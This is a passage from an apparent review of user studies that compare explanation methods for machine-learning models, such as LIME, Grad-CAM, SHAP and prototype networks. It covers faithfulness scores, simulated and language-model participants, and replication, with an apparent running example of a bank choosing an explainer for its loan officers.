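The experiment used two types of heatmap, and whenever one gave people the right impression, the other gave them the wrong one. The task may have been harder than spotting the bias in the husky and wolf classifier because people had to judge which of two areas mattered more, rather than just notice that the snow was coloured.

### LIME beside Grad-CAM

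Kares and colleagues tested LIME, Grad-CAM and guided backpropagation on the same standard image classifier, ResNet50. Guided backpropagation is a gradient method that passes only positive values back through the network, and its maps look like drawings of an object's edges. The analysis covered 166 people with degrees in information or communication technology, each of whom saw one kind of map.

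For each of 12 object classes, the participants saw three images with heatmaps and estimated what percentage of the class the network would classify correctly. They then marked which of six more images from the class they thought the network would get right.

| Explanation | Average error in estimating accuracy | Wrong answers about single images |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 18.1 points | 37% |
| Guided backpropagation | 20.3 points | 39% |
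| LIME | 21.3 points | 40% |

Grad-CAM's advantage over LIME is statistically significant on both measures, but it is small. Over the 72 single images, Grad-CAM users made about two fewer mistakes each than LIME users. Guided backpropagation also uses the network's internals, but its users didn't do significantly better than LIME's. So this experiment favours Grad-CAM rather than model-specific explainers in general.

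Kares and colleagues acknowledge that the way they displayed the maps may partly explain Grad-CAM's lead. The Grad-CAM group saw colours laid over a clearly visible photograph. In the LIME maps the photograph was only faintly visible, and the guided backpropagation maps had no photograph behind them. The researchers placed the original image directly above each map to reduce the problem, but people with LIME still had to match the highlighted patches to the photograph by eye. Drawing LIME's patches in colour over a clearly visible photograph would remove this difference in display without changing LIME's calculations.

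The experiment had no group without explanations, so it can't show whether any of the maps helped. Random guessing would be wrong on half of the single images, but that is a weak standard for comparison. If the network classified more than 63% of those images correctly, a person who marked every image as correct would have been right more often than the Grad-CAM group. People also overrated their grasp of the maps. After reading the instructions and trying two examples, 96% agreed that they had a good understanding of how to use the maps to evaluate a classifier.

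Three earlier comparisons, as Kares and colleagues summarise them, favour Grad-CAM over LIME, but not conclusively. Morrison and colleagues found that Grad-CAM helped people more than LIME in a game. Khadivpour and colleagues found similar accuracy with both, but only 20 people took part, each making five predictions per condition. With at most 100 answers for each explainer, the margin of error on the difference would be about 14 percentage points. Participants in that study preferred Grad-CAM, as did those in a study of chest scans by Ihongbe and colleagues. Kares and colleagues used longer questionnaires and found no significant difference in trust or satisfaction.

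Another medical study included LIME but not Grad-CAM. In *Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Human Decision Support System in the Medical Domain*, Knapič, Malhi and colleagues (2021) compared explanations of a network's decisions about images from a camera that patients swallow. They tested LIME, SHAP and Contextual Importance and Utility (CIU), which rates how important a feature is in the current case and how favourable its value is. Each method had 20 users, none with a medical background. CIU supported users' decisions best, and users found it easier to understand. Knapič and colleagues describe both LIME and SHAP as fitting a linear model to a black box, so the study compares LIME with alternatives but doesn't test whether reading a network's internals helps users.

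Few user studies compare one type of heatmap with another. *How explainable AI affects human performance* (2024), a systematic review, reports that most of the studies it discusses compared giving users a heatmap with giving them no explanation. That leaves little evidence on how often the choice of explainer matters. Tailoring a heatmap to its purpose does seem to help, since all the heatmaps in the review that were designed for a specific application worked better than standard ones.

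### Naming the object in a masked image

A recent experiment seems to put Grad-CAM ahead of black-box methods by a wider margin. In *MorphoSHAP*, Prabhakaran, Rocchi and Franchi (2026) tested Grad-CAM against three methods that estimate Shapley values for regions of an image. PartitionSHAP divides the image into rectangles, ShapBPT groups pixels into regions that follow the image's content, and their own method, MorphoSHAP, uses connected shapes such as a clock face or a street sign.

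The 43 participants saw a heatmap next to a copy of the photograph that showed only the most important region. They then chose the object from four options or answered "Not sure".

| Explanation | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 91.7% |
| MorphoSHAP | 89.7% |
| ShapBPT | 85.6% |
| PartitionSHAP | 81.6% |

Grad-CAM's lead over PartitionSHAP is probably real, but its lead over MorphoSHAP is well within the margin of error, which would be about 5 points even if all the answers were independent.

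Prabhakaran and colleagues call this task forward simulation, but they asked people "What is this object?" rather than what the network would output. A person can answer that question by recognising the visible part of the photograph, without learning anything about the network.

Maps therefore score higher on this task when they leave a recognisable part of the object visible. Suppose a photograph shows a dog in the snow and each map may reveal 10% of it. One map reveals the dog's head, while a second reveals half of the head and a strip of snow, so fewer people recognise the dog from the second map. If the network relies on the snow, as the husky and wolf classifier did, the second map is more faithful to the network but scores lower. A perfectly faithful map of that classifier might reveal only snow, in which case nobody could name the animal.

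The researchers made the comparison fairer by revealing the same area with every method, so Grad-CAM can't have won by showing more of the photograph. The methods still differed in which part they revealed. Grad-CAM's smooth maps tend to put their strongest values in one place, which probably makes the visible part easier to recognise than the same area in scattered pieces.

Revealing the central 10% of every image would be a useful control, because photographs often have the object in the middle and people might answer many correctly from that alone. If people scored nearly as well with this control as with Grad-CAM, the experiment would provide very little evidence about explanations. A better test would ask people to predict the network's output for misclassified photographs, because recognising the object would then lead them to the wrong answer.

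People's preferences again differed from their performance. When participants later saw all four heatmaps with the full photograph and its correct label, they chose MorphoSHAP as the best explanation 60.1% of the time and Grad-CAM only 15.2% of the time.

### Heatmaps or similar examples?

An image classifier's output can be explained with a heatmap or with similar photographs from the training data. Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021) compared the two in *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods and its correlation with automatic evaluation*. They tested 320 lay people on images of everyday objects and animals from ImageNet and on images of 120 dog breeds. Each person saw a photograph, the network's predicted label and its confidence, and judged whether the label was correct.

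One group saw nothing else. The others also saw one of four explanations:

- A Grad-CAM heatmap.
- A heatmap from Extremal Perturbation, which searches for the small part of the image that gives the predicted class the highest score.
- A control heatmap from a program that highlights the most noticeable object and ignores the classifier.
- The three most similar training images from the predicted class, where the network's last convolutional layer determined which images counted as similar.

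| Explanation | ImageNet | Dogs |
|---|---|---|
| None (label and confidence only) | 72.4% | 61.7% |
| Grad-CAM | 72.6% | 60.6% |
| Extremal Perturbation | 73.9% | 56.7% |
| Control heatmap | 72.1% | 61.7% |
| Three similar images | 76.1% | 57.2% |

On ImageNet, people did significantly better with similar images than with Grad-CAM or the control. The three kinds of heatmap didn't differ significantly. On the dog images, people shown similar images or Extremal Perturbation did significantly worse than people shown no explanation.

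Similar images probably help when the pictures shown for a wrong label look clearly different from the photograph. If the network calls some other bird a lorikeet, three photographs of lorikeets make the mistake easier to see. With dog breeds, the three most similar pictures of the wrong breed may look enough like the photographed dog to make the wrong label convincing. Every group also saw three random pictures of the predicted class before each question, so the advantage on ImageNet came from choosing similar pictures rather than just from seeing examples.

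These percentages look less impressive given the mix of test images. Nguyen and colleagues chose 150 images that the network classified correctly, 150 that it got wrong, and 150 that they had altered slightly to make the network fail. If each person's questions had the same mix, someone who rejected every label would have scored 67%. All five groups scored below that on the dog images.

Heatmaps looked more useful on unaltered photographs. The researchers adjusted the results to match how often easy and hard images occur in ImageNet. After this adjustment, a rule that accepted the network's label whenever its confidence was at least 0.55 was right 80.8% of the time. People who saw only the label and confidence were right 84.8% of the time, and people with heatmaps scored up to 88.8%.

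But one of the heatmaps that raised accuracy was the control, which contains no information about the classifier. The heatmaps may have raised accuracy by drawing people's attention to the object, which would help them judge the label without teaching them how the network works. On the dog images, people with heatmaps did worse than the confidence rule alone.

The choice of explainers also limits these results. Nguyen and colleagues dropped plain gradients, integrated gradients and SHAP after a pilot study because their maps were too noisy to be useful. The main experiment therefore compared two of the more readable kinds of heatmap, and neither clearly beat the control.

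*How explainable AI affects human performance* found that, across the wider literature, other types of explanation usually outperformed heatmaps. In one study it describes, the model's confidence scores helped people decide when to agree with it, but heatmaps did not. In a medical study, heatmaps improved diagnoses only when doctors also saw the model's predictions and scores.

### Networks with built-in explanations

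Kim, Meister and colleagues (2021), in *HIVE*, tested three self-explaining networks alongside Grad-CAM, with 950 participants in 19 small studies.

BagNet collects evidence from small regions of the image, adds it up for each class and predicts the class with the highest total. ProtoPNet compares parts of the image with stored patches from training photographs, called prototypes, and adds up the weighted similarities. ProtoTree also uses prototypes but arranges them in a decision tree, so each step depends on whether the image contains a particular patch.

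In the main task, people saw a photograph of a bird with four possible predictions and an explanation for each. The researchers hid the species names, so people had to choose the correct prediction from the explanations. For Grad-CAM and BagNet, people also picked the prediction they thought the network had made. Guessing would be right 25% of the time on both questions. In a separate task, people saw a single prediction with its explanation and judged whether the prediction was correct.

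| Result on bird photographs | Grad-CAM | BagNet | ProtoPNet | ProtoTree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chose the correct prediction when the network was right | 71.2% | 45.6% | 54.5% | 33.8% |
| Chose the correct prediction when the network was wrong | 26.4% | 32.0% | – | – |
| Identified the network's prediction when it was right | 69.2% | 50.4% | – | – |
| Identified the network's prediction when it was wrong | 53.6% | 30.0% | – | – |
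| Believed a single wrong prediction | 67.2% | 57.6% | 53.6% | 62.8% |

The self-explaining networks did no better than Grad-CAM when the network was right, and ProtoTree's users scored only a little above chance. But when people used Grad-CAM to judge one prediction at a time, they believed two thirds of the network's wrong predictions.

The task of identifying the network's prediction comes closest to testing understanding, although people could see the explanations while they answered. With Grad-CAM, they identified the prediction about half the time even when the network was wrong, so they weren't relying only on their own knowledge of birds. But their success may reflect leakage, if they learned to spot the map that looked most focused.

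BagNet predicts the class whose heatmap has the most evidence, so people shown four heatmaps only had to pick the reddest one to identify its prediction. They managed this just 50.4% of the time when the prediction was right and 30.0% when it was wrong. The maps evidently looked too similar for people to find the answer, even though the explanation contained it in full.

The prototype networks had a different weakness. ProtoTree's similarity scores had almost no correlation (0.06) with people's own ratings of how similar the patches looked. An explanation can accurately show that the network matched a wing to a stored patch and still mean little to a viewer who sees no resemblance. Difficulty with decision trees probably wasn't the cause, because participants correctly answered 86.5% of the questions about a simple example tree.

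As in other tests of self-explaining models, the results depend on the networks as well as their explanations. Each method also had its own display, and Kim and colleagues greatly simplified the prototype explanations after pilot studies. The full ProtoTree has 511 decision points, but participants made only the last two decisions themselves.

*On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) argues that such changes made the test unsuitable for prototype networks. The display sorted the prototypes by class and hid their activation values, but many of these networks use all the prototypes together and depend on those values. The paper also says that people give unreliable answers when they rate vague qualities on a fine scale. These are good reasons to doubt that participants saw the networks' real reasoning. But the full explanations had overwhelmed people in the pilot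 studies, so showing everything would probably not have helped.

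## Can cheaper measures replace tests on people?

Some tests on people are cheap. Colin and colleagues estimate that testing one heatmap method on one of their classifiers costs about $50, because it takes 30 crowdworkers a few minutes each. The bank can't recruit so cheaply. Its design needs at least 184 loan officers, plus 46 for each extra explainer or LIME setting. Researchers often avoid such costs by using a computed score, users' opinions or a program that takes the test in place of a person.

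### Faithfulness scores

Deleting what an explainer marks as important can test heatmaps as well as explanations of text. In the deletion test, a program removes an image's pixels in stages, most important first, and records the network's score for the class after each stage.

Suppose a network gives a photograph a score of 0.90 for "wolf", and the program removes a quarter of the pixels at a time. With one heatmap, the score falls to 0.30, 0.10, 0 and 0, and the area under the curve is 0.21. With another, it falls to 0.80, 0.50, 0.20 and 0, and the area is 0.49. Colin and colleagues subtract the area from 1 so that a higher number means a more faithful map. The two heatmaps then score 0.79 and 0.51.

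The deletion test can't remove a pixel, so it paints it another colour, such as black. This favours explainers that use the same colour in their own calculations, as occlusion does if both it and the test set pixels to zero. A half-black photograph is also unlike the images the network was trained on, and its score may fall for that reason alone. A variant of the test called ROAR retrains the network after each removal to avoid this problem.

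Colin and colleagues compared the explainers' deletion scores with how much each explainer had helped people predict the outputs of the three image classifiers. The scores didn't predict usefulness. If anything, more faithful explainers were slightly less useful, and some of the least useful ones had some of the best faithfulness scores. Two other faithfulness measures, Insertion and μFidelity, did no better.

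These results don't rule out a moderate relationship between faithfulness and usefulness. No explainer helped with the fox classifier, so a relationship could appear only for the other two classifiers, each with six explainers. With six points, a correlation has to exceed 0.81 to be statistically significant. Each usefulness score is also uncertain because it comes from about 30 people. Even so, someone who had relied on the deletion test to choose an explainer for these classifiers could easily have picked one of the worst.

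Colin and colleagues also tried two measures that take the viewer into account. One was heatmap complexity, which they estimated by compressing each map as a JPEG. Simpler maps were more useful on the husky and wolf classifier, but the leaf results were inconclusive. Complexity also couldn't explain the failure on the foxes, because those heatmaps weren't significantly more complex than the others.

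The other measure, how alike the regions an explainer highlighted in the two classes looked, worked better. Explainers were less useful when the regions looked more alike. The correlation between similarity and usefulness, calculated from the published scores, is −0.97 for the huskies and wolves, −0.62 for the leaves (not statistically significant) and −0.76 across all 18 combinations of explainer and classifier.

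A researcher could use this measure as a warning before recruiting anyone, but it doesn't check whether the heatmap shows what the network used. A fake explainer that always highlighted snow in photographs of wolves and grass in photographs of huskies would get an excellent score, even if the network used neither.

### Explanations of known correctness

Real explainers differ in appearance as well as faithfulness, so a comparison between them can't isolate the effect of faithfulness. In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) solved this by building their own explanations. They showed 200 people charts of a wavy line and asked them to predict which of two classes a simulated AI would choose. The AI chose class A if the line contained a particular peak and class B if it contained a particular valley. The peak or valley took up 15% of the line and lay among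 random ups and downs of similar size, so people needed the explanation to find it.

A heatmap marked the location but didn't show whether it held a peak or a valley. One group saw heatmaps in the right place. For the other three groups, the researchers shifted the heatmaps sideways so that only 85%, 70% or 55% of each one covered the right part of the line. The heatmaps otherwise looked the same. People practised on 20 charts with feedback and then predicted the AI's choice for 20 more, with heatmaps but without feedback.

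| Correctness of the heatmap | Average accuracy | Difference from fully correct | People who described the AI's rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 69.0% | – | 14 of 51 |
| 85% | 62.5% | −6.6 points (not significant) | 17 of 51 |
| 70% | 54.4% | −14.6 points (significant) | 4 of 50 |
| 55% | 52.5% | −16.5 points (significant) | 2 of 48 |

The loss between 85% and 70% correctness was also significant, at 8.1 points, but the loss between 70% and 55% was not. The comparison between 100% and 85% is inconclusive, since the 95% interval runs from a loss of 14.8 points to a gain of 1.7.

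Baer and colleagues suggest a threshold somewhere between 100% and 70% correctness, below which further errors make no difference. A simpler explanation is that accuracy could hardly fall further, because guessing gives 50% and the group with 70% correctness was already within 5 points of that. If everyone had guessed on all 20 charts, their scores would have had a standard deviation of about 11 points. The actual figures were 13.1 points at 70% correctness and 12.5 at 55%, so most people in both groups were probably guessing.

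Even with fully correct heatmaps, only 23 of the 51 participants predicted at least 16 of the 20 charts correctly, and many of the others stayed near chance. Of those 23, nine described the wrong pattern when asked what the AI used, and two reported no pattern.

These results are compatible with those of Colin and colleagues. Baer and colleagues varied correctness widely, kept the appearance constant and knew the right answer. Colin and colleagues compared explainers that also looked different, and they could only estimate faithfulness. Baer and colleagues add that differences in faithfulness scores between real explainers are often small, perhaps too small to affect people. Large errors can therefore make an explanation useless, even if small differences in a deletion score are a poor guide to how useful it is.

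So the bank could reasonably use a faithfulness score to reject an explainer that does very badly, but not to conclude that the higher-scoring of two reasonable explainers would help its officers more. The bank also can't convert a deletion score into the percentages that Baer and colleagues used, so it wouldn't know whether a gap between LIME and TreeSHAP was large enough to matter. And because every group in their experiment saw a heatmap, we can't tell from the results whether a poor explanation is worse than none.

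### Asking users what they think

Ratings are easy to collect, but in Hase and Bansal's study they didn't predict how well participants did. In Kaufman and colleagues' study, people who understood the loan model better tended to trust it less.

Baer and colleagues also found that 59% of people shown fully correct heatmaps agreed that they understood how the AI worked. When the heatmaps were 55% correct, 37% still agreed, although hardly anyone in that group could predict the AI's choices. Ratings were weakly to moderately correlated with accuracy when the heatmaps were fully correct (0.28 to 0.43), but mostly uncorrelated when they weren't. A developer therefore couldn't have relied on low ratings to identify a bad explainer in this experiment.

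Written answers can be more useful. When Baer and colleagues asked what pattern the AI used, 23 people described only the coloured areas, not the line underneath. Some of them may not have understood what the colours were for. A pilot study with a question like this could expose a confusing display before the main test.

Researchers can also check whether an explainer agrees with human intuition, as Lundberg and Lee did in the 2017 paper that introduced SHAP. They told crowdworkers how a simple model worked and asked them to divide the credit for its output among the inputs. One model gave a sickness score of 5 to a patient with either fever or cough, 2 to a patient with both, and 0 to a patient with neither. In another test, three men earned money based on the best score any of them achieved. People's answers agreed much more closely with Shapley values than with LIME or DeepLIFT.

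The sickness score shows why this agreement isn't enough. A patient with both symptoms scores 2 points higher than a patient with neither, because whichever symptom is counted first adds 5 points and the other removes 3. Each symptom's Shapley value is therefore ½ × 5 + ½ × (−3) = 1, which seems a natural way to split the 2 points. A doctor who subtracted the cough's 1 point would expect the score to fall to 1 if the cough cleared up, but it would rise to 5.

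Lundberg and Lee's participants also started from a known rule and produced the numbers, whereas real users start from the numbers and have to work out which of several possible rules produced them.

An explanation can match people's intuition and still be wrong about the model. Some researchers score heatmaps by how well they match the areas that people mark as important. Colin and colleagues point out that this test assumes the classifier relies on the same features as people. The husky and wolf classifier used the background, but a heatmap highlighting the animal's face would probably still score well. For a bank, the assumption would be most harmful when the classifier relied on something irrelevant, because loan officers would probably still approve of an explanation that listed past defaults first.

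### Training an algorithm to take the test

In *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation*, Chen, Johnson and colleagues (2022) replaced the participant with a machine-learning program called an agent. Their method, SimEvals, gives the agent the information a person would see. For forward simulation, the agent learns from example inputs, their explanations and the model's outputs, then predicts the model's outputs from new inputs and their explanations. The researchers train a separate agent for each explainer and another without explanations. If the LIME agent does better than the one without explanations, LIME's explanations contain information that helps with the task.

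Chen and colleagues tried this on three tasks. The agents in the first two groups of rows below had studied 16 examples. In the last group, each question came with 1,000 explained predictions.

| Task | Explanation | Agent's accuracy | People's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predict the model's output | LIME | 94.2% | 81.9% |
| | Anchors | 89.2% | 75.8% |
| | None | 82.3% | 70.7% |
| Say whether raising a feature raises the output | LIME | 94.5% | 69.4% |
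| | SHAP | 52.5% | 41.4% |
| | Additive model | 53.5% | 45.7% |
| | None | 55.6% | 48.6% |
| Say whether the training data had a planted fault | SHAP | 100% | 67.4% |
| | Additive model | 100% | 64.4% |
| | LIME | 75.9% | 48.0% |
| | None (model's predictions only) | 67.3% | 40.7% |

On the first task, the human results come from Hase and Bansal's income data. LIME raised the agent's accuracy by 11.9 points and people's by 11.2, but the agent and the people took different tests. The agent could see an explanation of every test input, while Hase and Bansal hid the explanations from people in their forward test. Their figures also include the counterfactual test, which the agent didn't take.

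Much of the agent's improvement came from leakage, because the LIME display included the fitted formula's own prediction, which is nearly the answer. When Chen and colleagues gave the agent only LIME's weights and 16 examples, its accuracy was 86.3%, 4 points better than with no explanation but less than the standard error of 5.5 points. With 1,000 examples, the weights raised accuracy from 88.7% to 96.3%. The agent scored 94.5% with SHAP and 16 examples, but SHAP has an advantage similar to that of the full LIME display because its values add up to the model's output.

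The other two tasks are a better test of the method because Chen and colleagues ran them on their own crowdworkers, 20 for each explanation, using the same material. In the second task, people saw a piece of furniture's height, length and predicted price, and said whether making it longer would raise the price. Each item had its own price model, so nobody could memorise one model's behaviour. People did significantly better with LIME than with anything else. We'd expect this because the task requires knowing the direction of a slope, and SHAP values are contributions, not slopes.

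In the third task, people looked at scatter plots of the explanations and said whether the model had a fault. For some models, the researchers had replaced missing ages in the training data with the average age, as Kaur and colleagues had done. People did significantly better with SHAP than with LIME. Which explainer worked better depended on the task, and the agents predicted this both times.

Chen and colleagues also used the agents to help design that experiment. The SHAP agent was right 63.2% of the time with one explained prediction per question, 84% with 10 and 99.8% with 100. The researchers therefore showed people 1,000 explanations at once. Without this check, they might have shown too few and wrongly concluded that SHAP didn't help.

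These gaps were large, however, with the LIME agent leading the SHAP agent by 42 points on the furniture task. Chen and colleagues warn that smaller gaps may not carry over to people. The result can also depend on the type of agent. When they repeated the furniture task with an agent made of decision trees instead of a neural network, the LIME agent scored 48% after 16 examples and 99.6% after 64, so a researcher who stopped at 16 would have rejected LIME, the explainer that helped people most.

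Agents also miss difficulties that people have. In pilot studies, people struggled with three or more measurements per item, so the final experiment used two. When told that a positive score meant a measurement contributed to a high price, many people assumed that increasing the measurement would raise the price. An agent doesn't read the instructions, so it couldn't have revealed this misunderstanding.

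An agent can also learn to correct a misleading explanation. If a faulty explainer reversed the sign of every number, an agent with enough examples would learn that negative numbers count in favour of an output, and would then do well. Many people would take the signs at face value and get the answers wrong.

If a well-trained agent does poorly with an explainer, it is reasonable to drop the explainer, since people are unlikely to find information that the agent can't. In a test on dog photographs, agents given heatmaps were right only 50–65% of the time about whether a network had learned from wrong labels. An agent given the network's predictions instead was right over 95% of the time. A good result shows only that the information is available, and people may still miss it.

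### A simulated fraud team

*A Case Study on Designing Evaluations of ML Explanations* (Martin, Chen and colleagues, 2023) used SimEvals to test LIME, TreeSHAP and TreeInterpreter on a real fraud-detection system. Each agent saw a transaction, the fraud model's score and the explainer's top six features. It learned from 1,000 transactions, then judged 500 more. The agents predicted whether a transaction was fraudulent, not what the model would output, so the experiment tested decisions rather than understanding of the model.

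The researchers measured the share of possible revenue lost to wrong decisions. If perfect decisions would have earned $100,000 and the agent's decisions earned $92,900, the loss is 7.1%.

| Explanation | Fraud model alone | Agent | Agent without the transaction data |
|---|---|---|---|
| TreeInterpreter | 10.2% | 7.1% | 7.2% |
| TreeSHAP | 10.9% | 8.1% | 9.7% |
| LIME | 16.4% | 10.3% | 15.2% |
| None (score only) | 13.3% | 9.7% | – |

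None of the explainers did significantly better than the score alone, which matches the result for the human analysts. Martin and colleagues take this as initial evidence for SimEvals. But two imprecise experiments can easily both show no significant difference, so the evidence would be stronger if SimEvals had correctly predicted a clear winner.

The table also can't be used to rank the explainers, because each row uses a different set of transactions. LIME's set was the hardest for the fraud model, which may be why the LIME agent lost the most revenue. Martin and colleagues argue that the agents weren't just copying the fraud model's score, since they did better than the model. But the agent without explanations also did better, and could have learned to do so from the transaction data, so the result doesn't show that the other agents used their explanations.

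The agents were less successful at predicting individual decisions. Martin and colleagues took pairs of transactions, one that an analyst had called fraudulent and one that the same analyst had approved, and checked which one the agent scored higher. The agents ranked the pair correctly 68–73% of the time, depending on the explainer. The fraud model's own score did about as well, at 70–73%. So training an agent on the explanations did not clearly improve predictions of an analyst's decisions over using the fraud model's score alone.

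The last column of the table shows that, without the transaction data, the agent lost little with TreeInterpreter or TreeSHAP but significantly more with LIME. Analysts might therefore work faster if they saw six features from one of the tree-reading explainers instead of all 112. To see whether analysts would accept this, the researchers asked three of them to rate how important each feature was to their own decisions, from 0 to 4. For fraudulent transactions, the listed features had an average rating of 2.21 for TreeInterpreter, 2.15 for TreeSHAP and 2.05 for LIME. These differences are small, and the ratings again measure only agreement with intuition. Martin and colleagues say that only a user study could establish whether the shorter display works.

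### Virtual participants who forget

The agents in SimEvals learn in whatever way gives the best predictions. In *CoAX*, Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim (2026) instead tried to copy how people reason, including their mistakes. They asked 20 students to think aloud while predicting a model's outputs from tables with five features. Students who saw signed attributions all added up the bars on each side, at least roughly. Those who saw only the size of each feature's importance used several strategies. Some looked for past cases with similar values on the important features, while others ignored the values and compared only the importance scores.

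Bin Rawshan and colleagues turned each strategy into a small program based on memory. When a virtual participant sees a new case x, each remembered example x′ has a weight of

S(x, x′) = exp(−α × d(x, x′) + A), where A = −0.5 × ln(t)

Here d is the distance between the two cases, α controls how quickly the weight falls with distance, and t is the time since the participant saw the example. The second part of the formula equals 1/√t, so an example seen four times as long ago counts half as much. The participant forgets an example once A falls below a threshold. The probability of choosing a class is that class's share of the total weight.

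The researchers then tested 335 people and worked out which strategy best fitted each person's answers. People who had studied explanations generally predicted outputs better than those who had never seen any, even when the explanations were no longer visible. About 14% of participants seemed to be answering at random. On the income data, virtual participants' average accuracy in each condition was very close to that of real people (correlation 0.988). Their success at matching individuals was less clear. For people who saw signed attributions, two of three standard machine-learning programs fitted the answers better than CoAX on a measure that penalises extra parameters (average scores of 21.3 and 22.3 against 25.7, where lower is better).

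Bin Rawshan and colleagues used 100 virtual participants per condition to compare explainers on one type of neural network. SHAP and LIME were about equally helpful, though LIME was less helpful when the display showed signed attributions. Raw gradients, which they call input gradients, did worst, and integrated gradients did better.

The simulation's design at least partly determines this ranking. Virtual participants who see signed attributions predict the output by adding them up, which suits SHAP values and integrated gradients better than LIME's weights or plain gradients. An explainer that reported slopes accurately would do badly here, even if it was best for predicting the effect of a change. The simulation also assumes that people would use integrated gradients the same way as LIME and SHAP, the only explainers the real participants saw.

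CoAX does have one advantage over SimEvals for the bank. Its virtual participants can study explanations and then predict new outputs without them, as the officers would in the main test. The bank could use CoAX to choose how many examples or features to try in a pilot study. Bin Rawshan and colleagues present the results of their virtual experiments as hypotheses and say that firm conclusions still require real user studies.

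### Language models as participants

A language model can read the same instructions and charts as a person, so it seems a more natural substitute for one than a purpose-built program. Bin Rawshan and colleagues cite earlier work that used language models to estimate how helpful people would find an explanation. Even an accurate estimate would replace only a rating, and it would have the same weaknesses.

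Using a language model to predict another model's outputs is closer to a test of understanding, but the choice of language model matters a lot. The two judges in *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* had 29% agreement, which limits how well they could both imitate people. If they matched a typical person's answers in fractions a and b of cases, they must agree with each other in at least a + b − 1 of cases. So a + b can be at most 1.29, and their average match with that person can be at most 64.5%.

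Background knowledge is another problem. A language model's training data probably included text about loans and widely used datasets, such as the census income data. Like a person, the language model might predict the bank classifier's decisions well just by estimating which applicants are creditworthy, unless the test balances the classifier's right and wrong decisions.

The bank could check a language model by giving it the same questions as the officers in a small pilot study and comparing how much switching from LIME to TreeSHAP changes the accuracy of each. Similar overall accuracy wouldn't be enough, since the model might be right about different applications or benefit from different explanations. But measuring a 10-point change in the officers' accuracy would again take 46 officers in each group, as many as the experiment that the check was supposed to replace. The check would be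 worthwhile only if the bank could reuse the language model for later comparisons.

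## Which findings have held up when tested again?

Researchers have run most experiments on explainers only once, so a striking result could be due to chance or to a detail of the set-up. A direct replication repeats an experiment with the same design and new participants. To replicate Hase and Bansal's income test, researchers would give new students the same network, records and LIME displays and check whether their accuracy again rose by about 11 points.

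A conceptual replication tests the same claim with a new design, such as a different network or task. If it succeeds, the claim probably doesn't depend on the details of the first experiment. A failure is harder to interpret, because the first finding may have been wrong or one of the changes may have affected the result.

*Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) reanalyses data from two earlier studies in which AI helped people spot deceptive text or judge the sentiment of a text. In the new analysis, all three kinds of explanation reliably improved decisions about deceptive text, but the two tasks differed a lot in how much explanations could add. A reanalysis can uncover mistakes in the original calculations, but it can't show whether new participants would behave the same way.

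Nobody appears to have published a direct replication of an experiment comparing LIME with a model-specific explainer. The closest case is two fraud-detection studies that used the same model, explainers and analysts but different designs.

### Why replications are rare

Few papers on explainable AI test explanations with people, which leaves few findings to retest. *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans* (2025) reports a search of 18,254 papers on explainable AI. Only 253 used terms such as "user experiments", and 128 of those, or 0.7% of the total, included some evaluation with people. The true share is probably higher, since a keyword search misses studies that use other terms, but it would have to be many times higher for such evaluations to be common.

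Repeating a study also requires its materials. Leguy, Jean and colleagues (2025), in *WebXAII*, point out that researchers usually build a new interface for each study and very rarely share it. Their software lets researchers describe a whole experiment in a configuration file. To demonstrate it, they rebuilt the interface of one published study, but this doesn't show whether the study's findings would hold up.

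*Challenging common interpretability assumptions in feature attribution explanations* warns that small differences between interfaces, even in the colours on the screen, can distort a repeated experiment. Some teams now share enough for others to avoid this problem. Baer and colleagues published their data, analysis scripts and chart code. *Do Users Benefit From Interpretable Vision?* (2022) makes its images, model, tutorial videos and the study itself available. It also estimates that comparing one kind of explanation with a baseline would cost about £1,400, so money isn't the main obstacle to repeating studies with lay people.

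Published descriptions of user studies often leave out details that a second team would need to repeat them. Rong and colleagues ask researchers to report how many people were in each group, how they recruited and paid them, and which statistical test they used. *Unjustified Sample Sizes and Generalizations in Explainable AI Research* (2023) reviewed 220 papers with user studies and found that few justified their sample sizes. If the first study was too small, a repeat of the same size may fail to detect a real effect.

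It makes little sense to look for the cause of a difference between explainers before replicating it, because many of these differences are small enough to be chance. *A Sim2Real Approach for Identifying Task-Relevant Properties in Interpretable Machine Learning* objects that a comparison of LIME, SHAP and Anchors doesn't reveal why one of them did best, so the result can't guide the choice of explainer for a new task. Repeating the comparison wouldn't fix that, but it would help show whether there is a difference to explain.

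### The same fraud analysts, tested twice

Jesus and colleagues studied an online retailer's fraud model, a variant of a random forest. Three professional analysts reviewed 200 transactions without the model's help, then 200 with its score, and finally 300 with explanations from each of LIME, TreeSHAP and TreeInterpreter. All three explainers used the same display, which listed six features and coloured each red or green to show whether it raised or lowered the risk.

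| What the analysts saw | Accuracy | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Transaction data only | 62.0% | 59.5 seconds |
| Data and score | 51.0% | 44.6 seconds |
| Data, score and LIME | 58.6% | 50.3 seconds |
| Data, score and TreeSHAP | 59.7% | 45.7 seconds |
| Data, score and TreeInterpreter | 56.5% | 43.0 seconds |

Jesus and colleagues used a 10% significance level, which accepts twice the usual risk of finding a difference where none exists. The fall in accuracy when the analysts saw the score (p = .08) and TreeInterpreter's speed advantage over TreeSHAP (p = .091) are significant only at that level. The evidence for TreeInterpreter's speed advantage over LIME is stronger (p < .01).

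The explainers didn't differ significantly in accuracy, but the experiment couldn't have detected a modest difference. The researchers chose the sample size to detect a gap of 15 percentage points. With 300 transactions per explainer, the margin of error on the difference between any two is about 8 points, and the largest difference was 3.2 points.

The similar accuracies are still surprising because the lists were so different. LIME's lists used only 34 of the 111 features, about a third as many as TreeSHAP's or TreeInterpreter's, and one feature appeared in 89.7% of them. On average, 41.0% of the features LIME listed also appeared in TreeSHAP's list, and 23.5% in TreeInterpreter's. Either the lists were about equally useful or the analysts didn't rely on them much. The analysts liked LIME least, which Jesus and colleagues attribute to its repetitive lists.

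Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues (2024), in *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods*, went back to the same retailer, fraud model and explainers. The same three analysts took part, with transactions they hadn't seen before. The researchers changed most of the rest:

- About 15% of the transactions were fraudulent, as in the analysts' real work, instead of half.
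- Analysts could pass a suspicious transaction to a senior colleague as well as approve or decline it.
- Each condition had 500 transactions.
- Two control explanations listed either random features or irrelevant ones, such as the last two digits of an internet address.
- The main measure was lost revenue instead of accuracy.

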